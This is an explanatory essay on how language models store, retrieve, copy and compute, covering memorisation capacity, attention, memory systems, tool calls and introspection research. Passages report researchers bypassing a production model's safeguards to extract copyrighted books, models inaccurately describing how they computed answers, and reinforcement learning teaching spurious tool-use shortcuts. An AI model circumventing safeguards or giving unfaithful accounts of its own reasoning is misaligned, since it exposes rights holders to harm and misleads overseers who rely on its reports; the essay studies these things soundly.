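Random facts are also easy to measure in bits. The birth dates came from 67,200 possibilities, so each contains about 16 bits (2^16 is 65,536). When the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about two bits per weight, so a birth date used the capacity of about eight weights. With 100 repetitions, they stored one bit per weight. Compressing the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.

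At two bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. When seven out of every eight training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text raised this to half.

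Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used strings of random tokens instead of facts and got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts, whereas Morris and colleagues counted any stored information that helped the model predict the strings. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for random labels, so no single constant applies to everything a network might store.

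Even at the highest of these figures, a model can't hold a complete copy of its training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, nearly 2,000 times less.

### Finding a fact without an address

The model can't read its own weights, and reading one wouldn't help, because no single weight holds a fact. It recalls a fact only when the prompt triggers the right computation, so it can fail to recall a fact that is in its weights.

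*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated facts a model had never stored from facts it had stored but couldn't recall. The frontier models had stored nearly all the facts in the test. Many of their remaining errors were failures of recall, and letting the models reason before answering corrected a substantial fraction of these. Reasoning may help because each related fact a model writes down acts as a further prompt.

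A model's ability to recall a fact from its weights can also depend on the direction of the question. Readers can search a library catalogue by title or author even if the librarian entered each book only once. But in 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that language models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. If the training text states only that an invented novelist, Ada Quill, wrote *The Salt Road*, the model may be able to say what Quill wrote but not who wrote *The Salt Road*. A test of this is fair only if the reverse statement follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping A and B can produce a statement the original doesn't support, as when "a whale is a mammal" becomes "a mammal is a whale".

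Later work found that the reversal curse depends on how the model learns. According to *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025), paraphrasing the training sentences doesn't help, but training on wholly or partly reversed text does. That paper also cites a theoretical argument that the curse is inherent in models that predict one token after another. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage, suffer less from it. The curse matters less for well-known facts, because the training text usually states them in both directions. A model can usually reverse a statement in its context, so the curse limits lookup in the weights.

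### Reciting the training text

Knowing a fact is different from remembering the sentence that stated it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book.

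The probability of an exact match is the product of the probabilities of all 50 tokens. A model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the whole passage 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. To check this threshold, they tested the models on a novel published after the models' training. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage reached a trillionth of the threshold.

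The results varied widely between books. Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of reproducing each of the passages that together covered 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Such passages covered only 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel that was also in its training data. Most of the 200 books were more like *Sandman Slim*. Cooper and colleagues also generated nearly all of the Harry Potter book from its opening, "Mr. and Mrs. D", using a short program that kept the model writing and supplied the chapter headings. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

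Repetition explains much of the difference. *Position* (2026), a review of research on training, concludes that a model has to be trained on a text repeatedly to memorise it word for word, and that apparent exceptions are often standard templates the model can reconstruct. Ordinary web pages are rarely repeated that often. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes giving models the first half of Portuguese documents from their training data. In over 99% of cases, the continuation matched the original for at most six words in a row.

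The length of the prompt also affects how much stored text a model reproduces. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The weights contained the text in both cases, but the short prompts usually failed to retrieve it.

A model can also recall a text almost correctly, whereas a memory chip that is working properly returns exactly what was stored. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes a passage that the model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits.

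Commercial models can recite books too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four of them the start of a book and repeatedly asked for more. For the same Harry Potter book, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the text nearly word for word and Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8%, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, at 4%, so its score is a poor measure of what its weights contain. Most experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

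A model is therefore unlikely to recall its training text perfectly from its weights. It can recite a few heavily repeated texts almost perfectly, but the weights don't preserve the wording of most of the text it was trained on.

### Attention as a lookup by similarity

The context is closer to computer memory, because the model can still access every token in it. But attention normally finds a token by how well it matches a query the model computes, whereas a memory chip finds data by its numbered position.

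At each step, an attention head produces a list of numbers called a query. Every earlier position has a key, which the head compares with the query, and a value, which is the information that position can pass on. The head scores each position by multiplying the query and key number by number and adding up the results. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and blends the values in those proportions to produce its output. Researchers call these shares attention weights, but they are activations, not trained weights.

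The conversion, called softmax, raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose a context has *n* items, and the right one scores *g* points higher than the other *n* − 1, which all score the same. The right item's share is

*e*^*g* / (*e*^*g* + *n* − 1) = 1 / (1 + (*n* − 1)*e*^(−*g*)).

The same lead goes much less far in a long context:

| Items in the context | Share with a lead of 10 | Share with a lead of 20 |
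|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | above 0.9999 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.9998 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.998 |

With 100,000 items and a lead of 10, 82% of the blend comes from the wrong items. A lead of 20 makes the lookup almost exact. If the context becomes ten times as long, the lead has to grow by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, to keep the share the same. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves the general form of this rule.

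A network can't increase the highest score's lead forever. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay between fixed limits, every item's share must eventually shrink towards zero as the context grows. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies this dilution as the reason a small model failed to find documents in contexts of up to a million tokens. It examines changes to the softmax, such as multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the context's length, and methods that shortlist documents first so that fewer items compete. Percepta's compiled machine avoided the problem by taking only the highest-scoring entry.

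Scores in real contexts vary more than in the example of 99,999 equally poor matches. Most tokens may score far below the right one, while a few near-duplicates score almost as high. If another token has the same score as the right one, the right one gets at most half the attention, however far both score above the rest, so near-duplicates are often a bigger problem than the length of the context.

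### Finding one passage among a million tokens

The standard test of long-context retrieval is Needle in a Haystack. The tester hides a sentence at a chosen depth in a long run of unrelated essays and asks the model for the fact it contains (*You don't need long context*, 2026). According to *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), recent models almost always pass, but their retrieval still relies heavily on matching words and gets much worse when the relevant information is scattered over many places.

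Harder tests use needles that resemble one another. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes OpenAI's MRCR test, in which the model reads a long artificial conversation where the user makes the same request several times. The model then has to reproduce the reply to one of those requests, such as the third. All the replies answer the same request, so the model has to keep track of their order.

The strongest models are now very good at this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives results for the version with eight needles:

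| Length of context in tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

A million tokens is roughly the length of several long novels, and no person could recall that much text this accurately after a single reading. However, a memory chip that returned the right data only 96.3% of the time would be faulty.

Finding a passage is also easier than using everything in the context. *CorpusQA* (2026) tests models on questions that depend on a whole collection of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.19 with 128,000 tokens and 50.73 with a million. That model dates from 2025, and newer ones probably do better, but a perfect score on finding passages doesn't guarantee a good score on questions like these.

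### Why copying can fail

Copying a string should be the easiest test, since the answer is already in the context. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on copying strings of 128 to about 4,100 characters that used only two symbols, and on turning lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. All three models failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer ones.

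Wen and colleagues had chosen strings with a lot of repetition. To test whether the repetition caused the copying errors, they made 1,000-symbol strings by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols and then changing some symbols at random. The more of the repeats they left intact, the worse the models copied.

A model can copy a string in two natural ways. One is to keep count of the position and fetch the symbol at the same position in the original, as a computer would. The other is to look at the last few symbols written, find the same sequence in the original and write whatever comes next. The second method fails on a string such as 0110111, because 011 appears twice, followed once by 0 and once by 1. In small networks that Wen and colleagues trained, attention combined both methods, and on failed copies it periodically shifted to wrong symbols nearby.

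Random text seldom repeats a sequence long enough to cause copying errors. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly, but on long runs of the same letter they often stopped too early or carried on far too long. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters.

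A transformer can do better if its design gives it something like an address. Guo and colleagues trained a two-layer network that records each token's distance from a marker at the start of the string as four remainders, after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. Each remainder is a point on a circle, like the circles GPT-J uses for numbers. A distance of 12 gives the remainders 2, 5, 1 and 12, and the next distance with the same four is 5,017, which is 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 greater.

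The network trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters and copied nearly perfectly up to 5,000, including strings of a single repeated letter. Just beyond 5,005, its accuracy on random and moderately repetitive strings collapsed. Because the remainders start to repeat at that point, the sudden failure is good evidence that the network used them as addresses. Wen and colleagues got a similar benefit by treating text as a grid with one row per line, which puts each symbol of the copy directly below its original.

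A model can recall distinctive material in its context almost perfectly, even when the context is very long. Recall is less reliable when the material looks the same in many places, and even a few hundred identical letters can cause an error.

### Files and notes

A stored file keeps its contents exactly, even if they are long or repetitive. To read the file, the model makes a tool call that returns the contents as tokens in its context. The model then reads them through attention, like any other text.

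Assistants need files because a new conversation starts with an empty context and ordinary use doesn't change the weights. Anything an assistant remembers from last month is there because a program saved it and put it back into the context. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) examines 12 such memory systems and divides their work into four parts. Suppose a user mentions in March that they have moved from Leeds to York:

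1. **Extraction.** The system, often with the help of a language model, picks out what seems worth keeping and writes "lives in York".
2. **Storage.** It saves this as a text note, a database entry or part of a network of linked facts.
3. **Retrieval.** In June, the user asks for a dentist nearby. The system searches its notes and puts the most relevant ones into the context. A common method converts the notes and the question into lists of numbers and picks the notes whose lists are closest to the question's.
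4. **Maintenance.** It merges duplicates and removes notes that are out of date, such as "lives in Leeds".

Any of these steps can go wrong even when the disk works perfectly. Extraction may leave out the move, or maintenance may leave both cities in the notes, so the notes contradict each other. Retrieval by similarity may return a note about last year's dental appointment instead of the address. In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and Kolhe (2026) argue that a single accuracy score can't show which step failed. They built five sets of questions, each designed to stress summarising, storing or retrieving.

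The model can also fail to use a note that is in its context. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, failed to act on the correct fact 45% to 53% of the time when it was in their context. The pilot study used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model, so these figures probably overstate the failure rate for current models. But they show that a system can store and retrieve a fact correctly without helping the user.

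Long tasks run into the same difficulty within a single session. When the context fills up, the software usually replaces the earlier text with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can lose details, such as why an attempted bug fix failed. In its coding product, Codex, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes from one context to the next and search the full text of earlier ones. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), which presents a test with histories of more than 100 million tokens, also reports that accuracy improved when a coding agent could search stored files with its ordinary tools.

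If the original text is stored, a model can still find details that were left out of a summary, provided it searches for them. The files can be expected to preserve the text exactly, but the model has to search for the right thing and read it correctly. Sometimes it doesn't need to read the text at all. If it uses a program to copy a file containing 300 b's, the copy will have 300 b's, because the letters never pass through the model.

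## Tool calls as the route to exact computation

A model can call a program to multiply numbers, just as it can call one to copy a file. Commercial assistants often use tool calls for large calculations, so they can give exact answers to problems the model would get wrong by itself.

### One multiplication, step by step

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked language models to square 4834314033913, which is far too hard for even a frontier model to do directly.

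Before the model starts, the serving software adds a description of each available tool to the context, including the tool's name and the format of a request. The model's only other knowledge of such tools comes from training. Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, a guide for developers, mentions a version of the tool whose description includes a 90-second limit on each piece of code, so that Claude can plan around it.

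The model then generates tokens as usual, and the first few determine whether it is writing an answer or a tool call. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude runs code for tasks such as long calculations or arithmetic with large numbers, and answers simple arithmetic directly. Here the model would write the tool's name and a short program, such as `print(4834314033913 * 4834314033913)`.

The serving software recognises the format, stops generating tokens and sends the program to a Python interpreter. Python converts the digits to binary numbers. Their product needs 85 bits, more than the 64 that a processor normally stores as one number, so Python does long multiplication, multiplying the numbers in pieces and adding up the results with carries. Every step is exact. The program prints 23370592178488182514091569.

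The software adds these digits to the context and runs the model again. The model still has to copy all 26 digits into its answer to the user, which it does through attention. At three digits per token, the copy takes nine tokens, and any of them can be wrong.

The software runs a tool only when the request is in the right format. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting. The model described its intention to call one but never wrote a valid request, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

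Longer problems can take several calls. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox that keeps its variables from one call to the next. If the first program stores the product as `x`, a later one can use `x` without the model writing out the digits again.

### Another computer's arithmetic

The program normally runs on a different machine from the model. Large models run on graphics chips or specialised AI chips such as Google's TPUs, while Anthropic's sandbox has one ordinary processor, 5 GiB of memory and no internet connection, and is isolated from its host system. OpenAI describes its equivalent as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine". So when a model uses a tool to get the 26 digits, it is using another computer's multiplier rather than the arithmetic of its own hardware.

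A tool call lets a model use a computer, whether or not it is the one running the model. Someone who runs a small model at home may have the model and the tool on the same computer, perhaps even on the same processor. But the numbers still pass between them as text, which the software could just as well send to a computer on another continent.

### How much a token can carry

Everything that passes between the model and the tool has to go through tokens. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000 bits, which is about 17. The activations inside the network are much larger. In Llama 3.3 70B, the activations at one position after one layer are a list of 8,192 numbers. At 16 bits each, they occupy

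8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits,

nearly 8,000 times as much as a token can carry.

Both figures are upper limits. Many tokens are easy to predict and convey much less than 17 bits, and the 131,072 bits of activations surely include a lot of redundancy and noise. The true ratio could be well above or below 8,000, but one token clearly can't convey most of what the network computes at each step.

The small amount of data each token carries hardly matters for arithmetic. A 13-digit number contains about 43 bits and fits into five tokens. A short program can also request a lot of computation. For example, `print(sum(n*n for n in range(1000000)))` takes a few dozen tokens at most and makes the interpreter do a million multiplications.

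Bulk data is a bigger problem. A file of a million 64-bit numbers contains up to 64 million bits, so the model would need nearly four million tokens to read it, even if every token carried as many bits as it could. It is better to leave the data in the sandbox. Anthropic lets Claude write programs that call other tools, such as a database query, and process the results before returning anything. Claude can also filter web search results in the sandbox, so that only the useful parts enter the context.

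Calling a tool through text is also slow, and a calculator connected to the model's activations avoids most of the delay. Dugan and colleagues attached one to Llama 3, and the combined system produced answers with less than a fiftieth of the tokens that GPT-4o needed when it wrote code.

### What a calculator repairs

In the tests of long addition by Bie and colleagues, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code was far more accurate than the rest. It usually computed the sum with a short Python program, and its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

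A model should rarely miscopy random digits, but repetitive ones are riskier. The factorial of 100, for instance, ends in 24 zeros, and a model could easily write one too many. A developer can avoid the problem by having the program save its result as a file. With Anthropic's tool, the user can download that file, so the model doesn't have to copy the digits.

A skipped tool call may be harder to notice, because a wrong answer can look reasonable. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small models on multiplication without tools. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, gave wrong answers that differed from the correct product by only 1.1% on average.

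Wu and colleagues tested each model on three kinds of problem without a calculator, with a compulsory calculator and with an optional one. They limited each model's output to 512 tokens. The table shows how four models did when the calculator was optional, with the share of problems on which they used it in brackets.

| Model | Squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits | Products of several shorter numbers | Word problems with large numbers |
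|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% (97%) | 100% (61%) | 65% (31%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% (100%) | 100% (97%) | 61% (63%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 95% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 59% (56%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) | 2% (97%) |

Most of the downloadable models got almost none of the squares right without the calculator, but the three larger models in the table got nearly all of them right with it. A tool can therefore prevent almost all errors in a simple calculation.

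A calculator helps much less with word problems. In one, a robe takes 2287720 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and the model has to find the total. It must work out that it should halve the number and add the result to the original before a calculator is any use. The scores probably also understate what the models can do, because a program made the problems by replacing the small numbers in school exercises with random large ones, which can leave a story that makes little sense.

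Having a calculator doesn't mean a model can use it well. Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator for all 1,000 squares and got every one wrong. On the word problems, making it use the calculator corrected 10 answers but made 219 correct answers wrong. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model's handling of the tool, since the same calculator worked well for the other models. Llama 3.2 3B is very small, so its failures are weak evidence about the best models. But GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, also skipped many calculator calls that would have corrected its answers to word problems.

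Stronger models use an interpreter to explore a problem as well as to finish a calculation. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that derived a possible answer, √3, from a simple case of a maths problem and then ran code to test it on other cases. It also describes models reworking a problem until an algorithm, such as an exhaustive search, could solve part of it. The interpreter makes these approaches practical, because checking thousands of cases in writing would take far too many tokens.

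### Learning when to call

In early program-aided prompting methods, such as PAL and Program of Thoughts, a model writes its reasoning as code and an interpreter runs it. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025) reports that this substantially improved models' maths. Schick and colleagues trained Toolformer (2023) to insert its own tool calls, using as examples only calls whose results helped the model predict the text that followed.

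Models now often call tools when they don't need to. Sun and colleagues built a set of tasks that includes arithmetic ranging from 20 + 20 to calculations with trillions, factual questions, and short programs to trace. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive led them to make fewer calls, including fewer necessary ones. For one small Qwen model, each call avoided on a hard task lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much as a call avoided on an easy task.

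The model's activations seem to contain the information needed to decide better when to call a tool. Sun and colleagues recorded which tasks each model could solve without tools, then trained a probe to predict this from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the reply began. The probe scored between 0.89 and 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they used it to start the model's reply with a sentence saying whether it needed a tool, the number of calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

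The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that models "already know" when to call a tool. The probe may be detecting something simpler, such as the length of the numbers or the type of task, which would predict failure quite well without any self-assessment by the model. The probe can save calls in either case, as long as its predictions are right.

Another approach uses reinforcement learning to improve the decision itself. The simplest reward depends only on the final answer, so in a successful attempt it reinforces a pointless call as much as a necessary one. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) instead trains a second estimate, the chance of eventual success at each point in the attempt, and credits each step with the change in that chance. If a model has a 2% chance of squaring a 13-digit number before a call and a 98% chance once it has the output, the call receives a credit of 0.96. If the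 question is 12 × 3 and the chance is 99% both before and after, the call receives no credit. Models trained this way made 53% fewer unnecessary calls than those trained with the best competing method.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to call tools in response to irrelevant cues. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, which usually need a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually need Python. In one run, they put a meaningless tag that looked like a web index entry in front of every factual question. When they then tested the model on school maths problems, its rate of search calls was 0.9% without the tag and 40.1% with it.

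The code-suggesting tags from the maths problems had much less effect on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model improved at factual questions during training but hardly at maths, so it never learned to rely on Python. If they are right, a model may become more prone to such shortcuts as it gets better with a tool.

To fix this, they had another model judge whether each call was necessary, and deducted 0.5 from the reward for each one that wasn't. A correct answer earned 1, so two needless calls cancelled it out. After this training, the rate of search calls was 0.2% with or without the tag, and accuracy on the school problems was higher than without the penalty. The experiment was small and artificial, but it shows that a correct final answer is not enough to tell whether a model has learned to use a tool sensibly.

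### Whether the calculator is part of the AI

One commenter in the 2016 forum debate argued that a calculator an AI uses constantly is part of the AI. If so, a model with a code tool is good at arithmetic, and its mistakes without the tool are irrelevant.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known case for a view of this kind in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the facts he needs in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address. They argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, just as a person with a normal memory would. They count the notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents.

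A code tool only partly meets these conditions. It isn't always available, because developers using Anthropic's service must include it in the request, and the same model can answer without it. Models also don't use it consistently, as GPT-OSS-120B's 31% on word problems shows. They do seem to accept its results, since the better models could hardly have scored close to 100% on the squares if they had often ignored them.

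Training can make a model depend more heavily on its tool. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model trained to reason with code did significantly worse on competition maths when it had to reason in text alone. The paper suggests that running code had become one of the model's fundamental functions. I think the result shows only dependence. A model can depend on a tool without the tool being part of it, just as a driver can depend on satellite navigation.

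The connection is also imperfect. Anthropic warns that when developers give Claude a second place to run code, it sometimes uses the wrong one or acts as if the two shared files. People make the same kind of mistake when they work on two computers.

The standard reply in 2016 was that humans have calculators too. Clark and Chalmers's argument doesn't defeat this reply, because it would make a calculator part of a person as well as an AI if both relied on it in the same way, and both would then be good at arithmetic. The AI's advantage has to come from how well it can use the calculator.

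Speed is the clearest difference. To square the 13-digit number, the model needs perhaps 20 tokens for the request and nine for the answer. Leeney measured 23 milliseconds a token for a model running alongside a text-based calculator. At that rate, the calculation takes about 0.7 seconds, plus any delay in reaching the sandbox. A person who presses three keys a second needs about nine seconds to enter the number twice and another nine to type out the result. The model is roughly 25 times as fast and can make thousands of calls without tiring.

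The comparison is less one-sided for reliability. Both people and models can enter a digit wrongly, though a good model probably does so less often when the digits are random. But a person who picks up a calculator usually knows that the sum is too hard to do mentally, whereas models still often misjudge whether they can do a sum without a tool.

A model may differ most from a person with a calculator in how closely it can be joined to the tool. Engineers can adjust a model's weights to suit a tool, and every copy of those weights then has the skill. They can also connect a calculator directly to the model's activations, which nobody can yet do with a person's neurons. These advantages come from being digital, but they depend on engineers doing the work.

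Whether to count the calculator therefore depends on the purpose. A user who wants a multiplication done correctly should judge the model and its tool together. Someone asking what a stolen copy of the weights could do should leave out the calculator but count the model's skill at writing tool requests, which is in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can connect the model to a Python interpreter with a few lines of code.

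## What a model can tell about its own workings

Models often misjudge whether they need a calculator, and they can be wrong about how they did a sum without one. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the 1, but its circuits had combined a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. People wrote the explanations in its training text, and people carry the 1, so a model that predicts such text well will also describe carrying the 1. None of that text explained how a network should add, so the model had to develop its own method. Ordinary training has no step that compares the explanation with the computation.

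A model's explanation of how it solved a problem sometimes matches its internal activity. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps agreed with what Anthropic saw in its activations. On one that needed the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but Anthropic found no trace of it. The match on the first problem is only weak evidence that Claude inspected itself, because a person would describe the square root problem the same way. A good test needs a question that the model couldn't answer correctly by repeating what people say.

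*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, which rules out Haiku's account of its sum. It must also be grounded, so that a different internal state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it says so because of its training and would say so even if its internal state were different. The state must influence the report internally, so a model that notices it keeps mentioning the sea doesn't qualify, since anyone reading the text could notice that. Finally, the model must register the state as its own before putting it into words. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence for this condition.

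### How earlier activations reach a later answer

A model's report of its internal state is grounded only if a physical route leads from that state to the words. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) maps the possible routes in a transformer. Activity at one point can depend on activity in any earlier layer, at the same position in the text or an earlier one.

Suppose Haiku estimates the total at the equals sign. When the user later asks about the method, attention can still read information from that position, including any trace of the estimate. A model can therefore report on some of its own activity without access to the chip.

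If information first appears in layer 25 of a 32-layer network, only the last seven layers can use it at later positions through this route, leaving little processing to turn it into a report. The model's weights must also use the route.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences, added a pattern to its activations while it processed one of them, and asked it which sentence that was. They also trained a probe to answer the same question from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

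| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe scored 37.2% even before training, when the weights were random, so the architecture alone carries some information about earlier activations forward. The model learns to report this information much later. The finished model's score fell to 37.7% when the researchers added the pattern a few layers further on.

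### Predicting its own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. One question gave the model the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the continuation it would write. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer was "u". The model had to answer without writing "Fuji" first.

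Binder and colleagues found that models not trained to predict their own behaviour did about as well at it as someone who always gave the most common answer. They then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on other kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. More training examples didn't close the gap between a model's predictions of itself and the other model's predictions of it.

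In a further test, researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which were about GPT-4o. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating facts from the earlier training.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with its middle layers working out "Fuji" as they would for the original prompt and later layers picking out the second letter. This would explain why the method fails for long answers. For example, the models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, and a model cannot compose a review in a single forward pass. The advantage also disappeared on some short answers. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether a challenge from the user would change its answer, but GPT-4o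 was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that this kind of comparison can mislead. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so a model may predict itself best simply because nothing else resembles it as closely. A fairer comparison would use a very similar model, such as one with the same design and training data but different random starting weights.

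Song and colleagues tested 21 downloadable models, including such twins, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". For each pair, they measured the probability that the model gave each sentence, and also asked the model which sentence was better. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match a twin's.

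Each model's answers were mostly sensible, but they matched its own probabilities no better than they would match those of a similar model. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. A second experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result. This held even for strings of random words, which have no correct answer that could lead the models to agree.

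The two studies are compatible, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also did badly before such training. It is uncertain whether the advantage that Binder and colleagues found after training would hold against a near-twin. If a twin did equally well, the model would have no private knowledge, though its prediction could still depend causally on its own simulation.

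### Describing preferences that training put there

Another way to rule out common knowledge is to give a model preferences that nobody could guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice, such as Macbeth, who chose between flats. Each option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character chose the option with the higher weighted total.

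The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever including the importance numbers. In fresh conversations, they then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, and compared the replies with how much each attribute actually influenced the models' new choices. The table gives the correlations.

| Model's training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
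| No training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained to report importance accurately | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the first row, the control, models without the training could not guess the preferences, so common sense doesn't explain the later scores. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, accounting for about 29% of the variation. The last row covers characters left out of the training in accurate reporting. That training also improved reports about preferences the researchers hadn't altered, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o. The best figure Plunkett and colleagues cite for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

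The models reported their preferences in conversations that didn't include their choices, so they couldn't have worked out the preferences by rereading their answers. But Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices might have taught a model both to choose tall ceilings and to say that tall ceilings matter, without what it said depending on what it chose.

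### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey's main experiment tests for that dependence by changing the model's internal state directly. Lindsey found a pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording a model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its network, and asked it to say whether it noticed one and what it was about. In some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the activations at one layer while the model answered.

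A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported noticing something before it mentioned the word. The order mattered because once "dust" is in the text, the model can read it there.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time when the injection was made about two-thirds of the way through the network at the most effective strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to notice one, but some versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests gave many false alarms.

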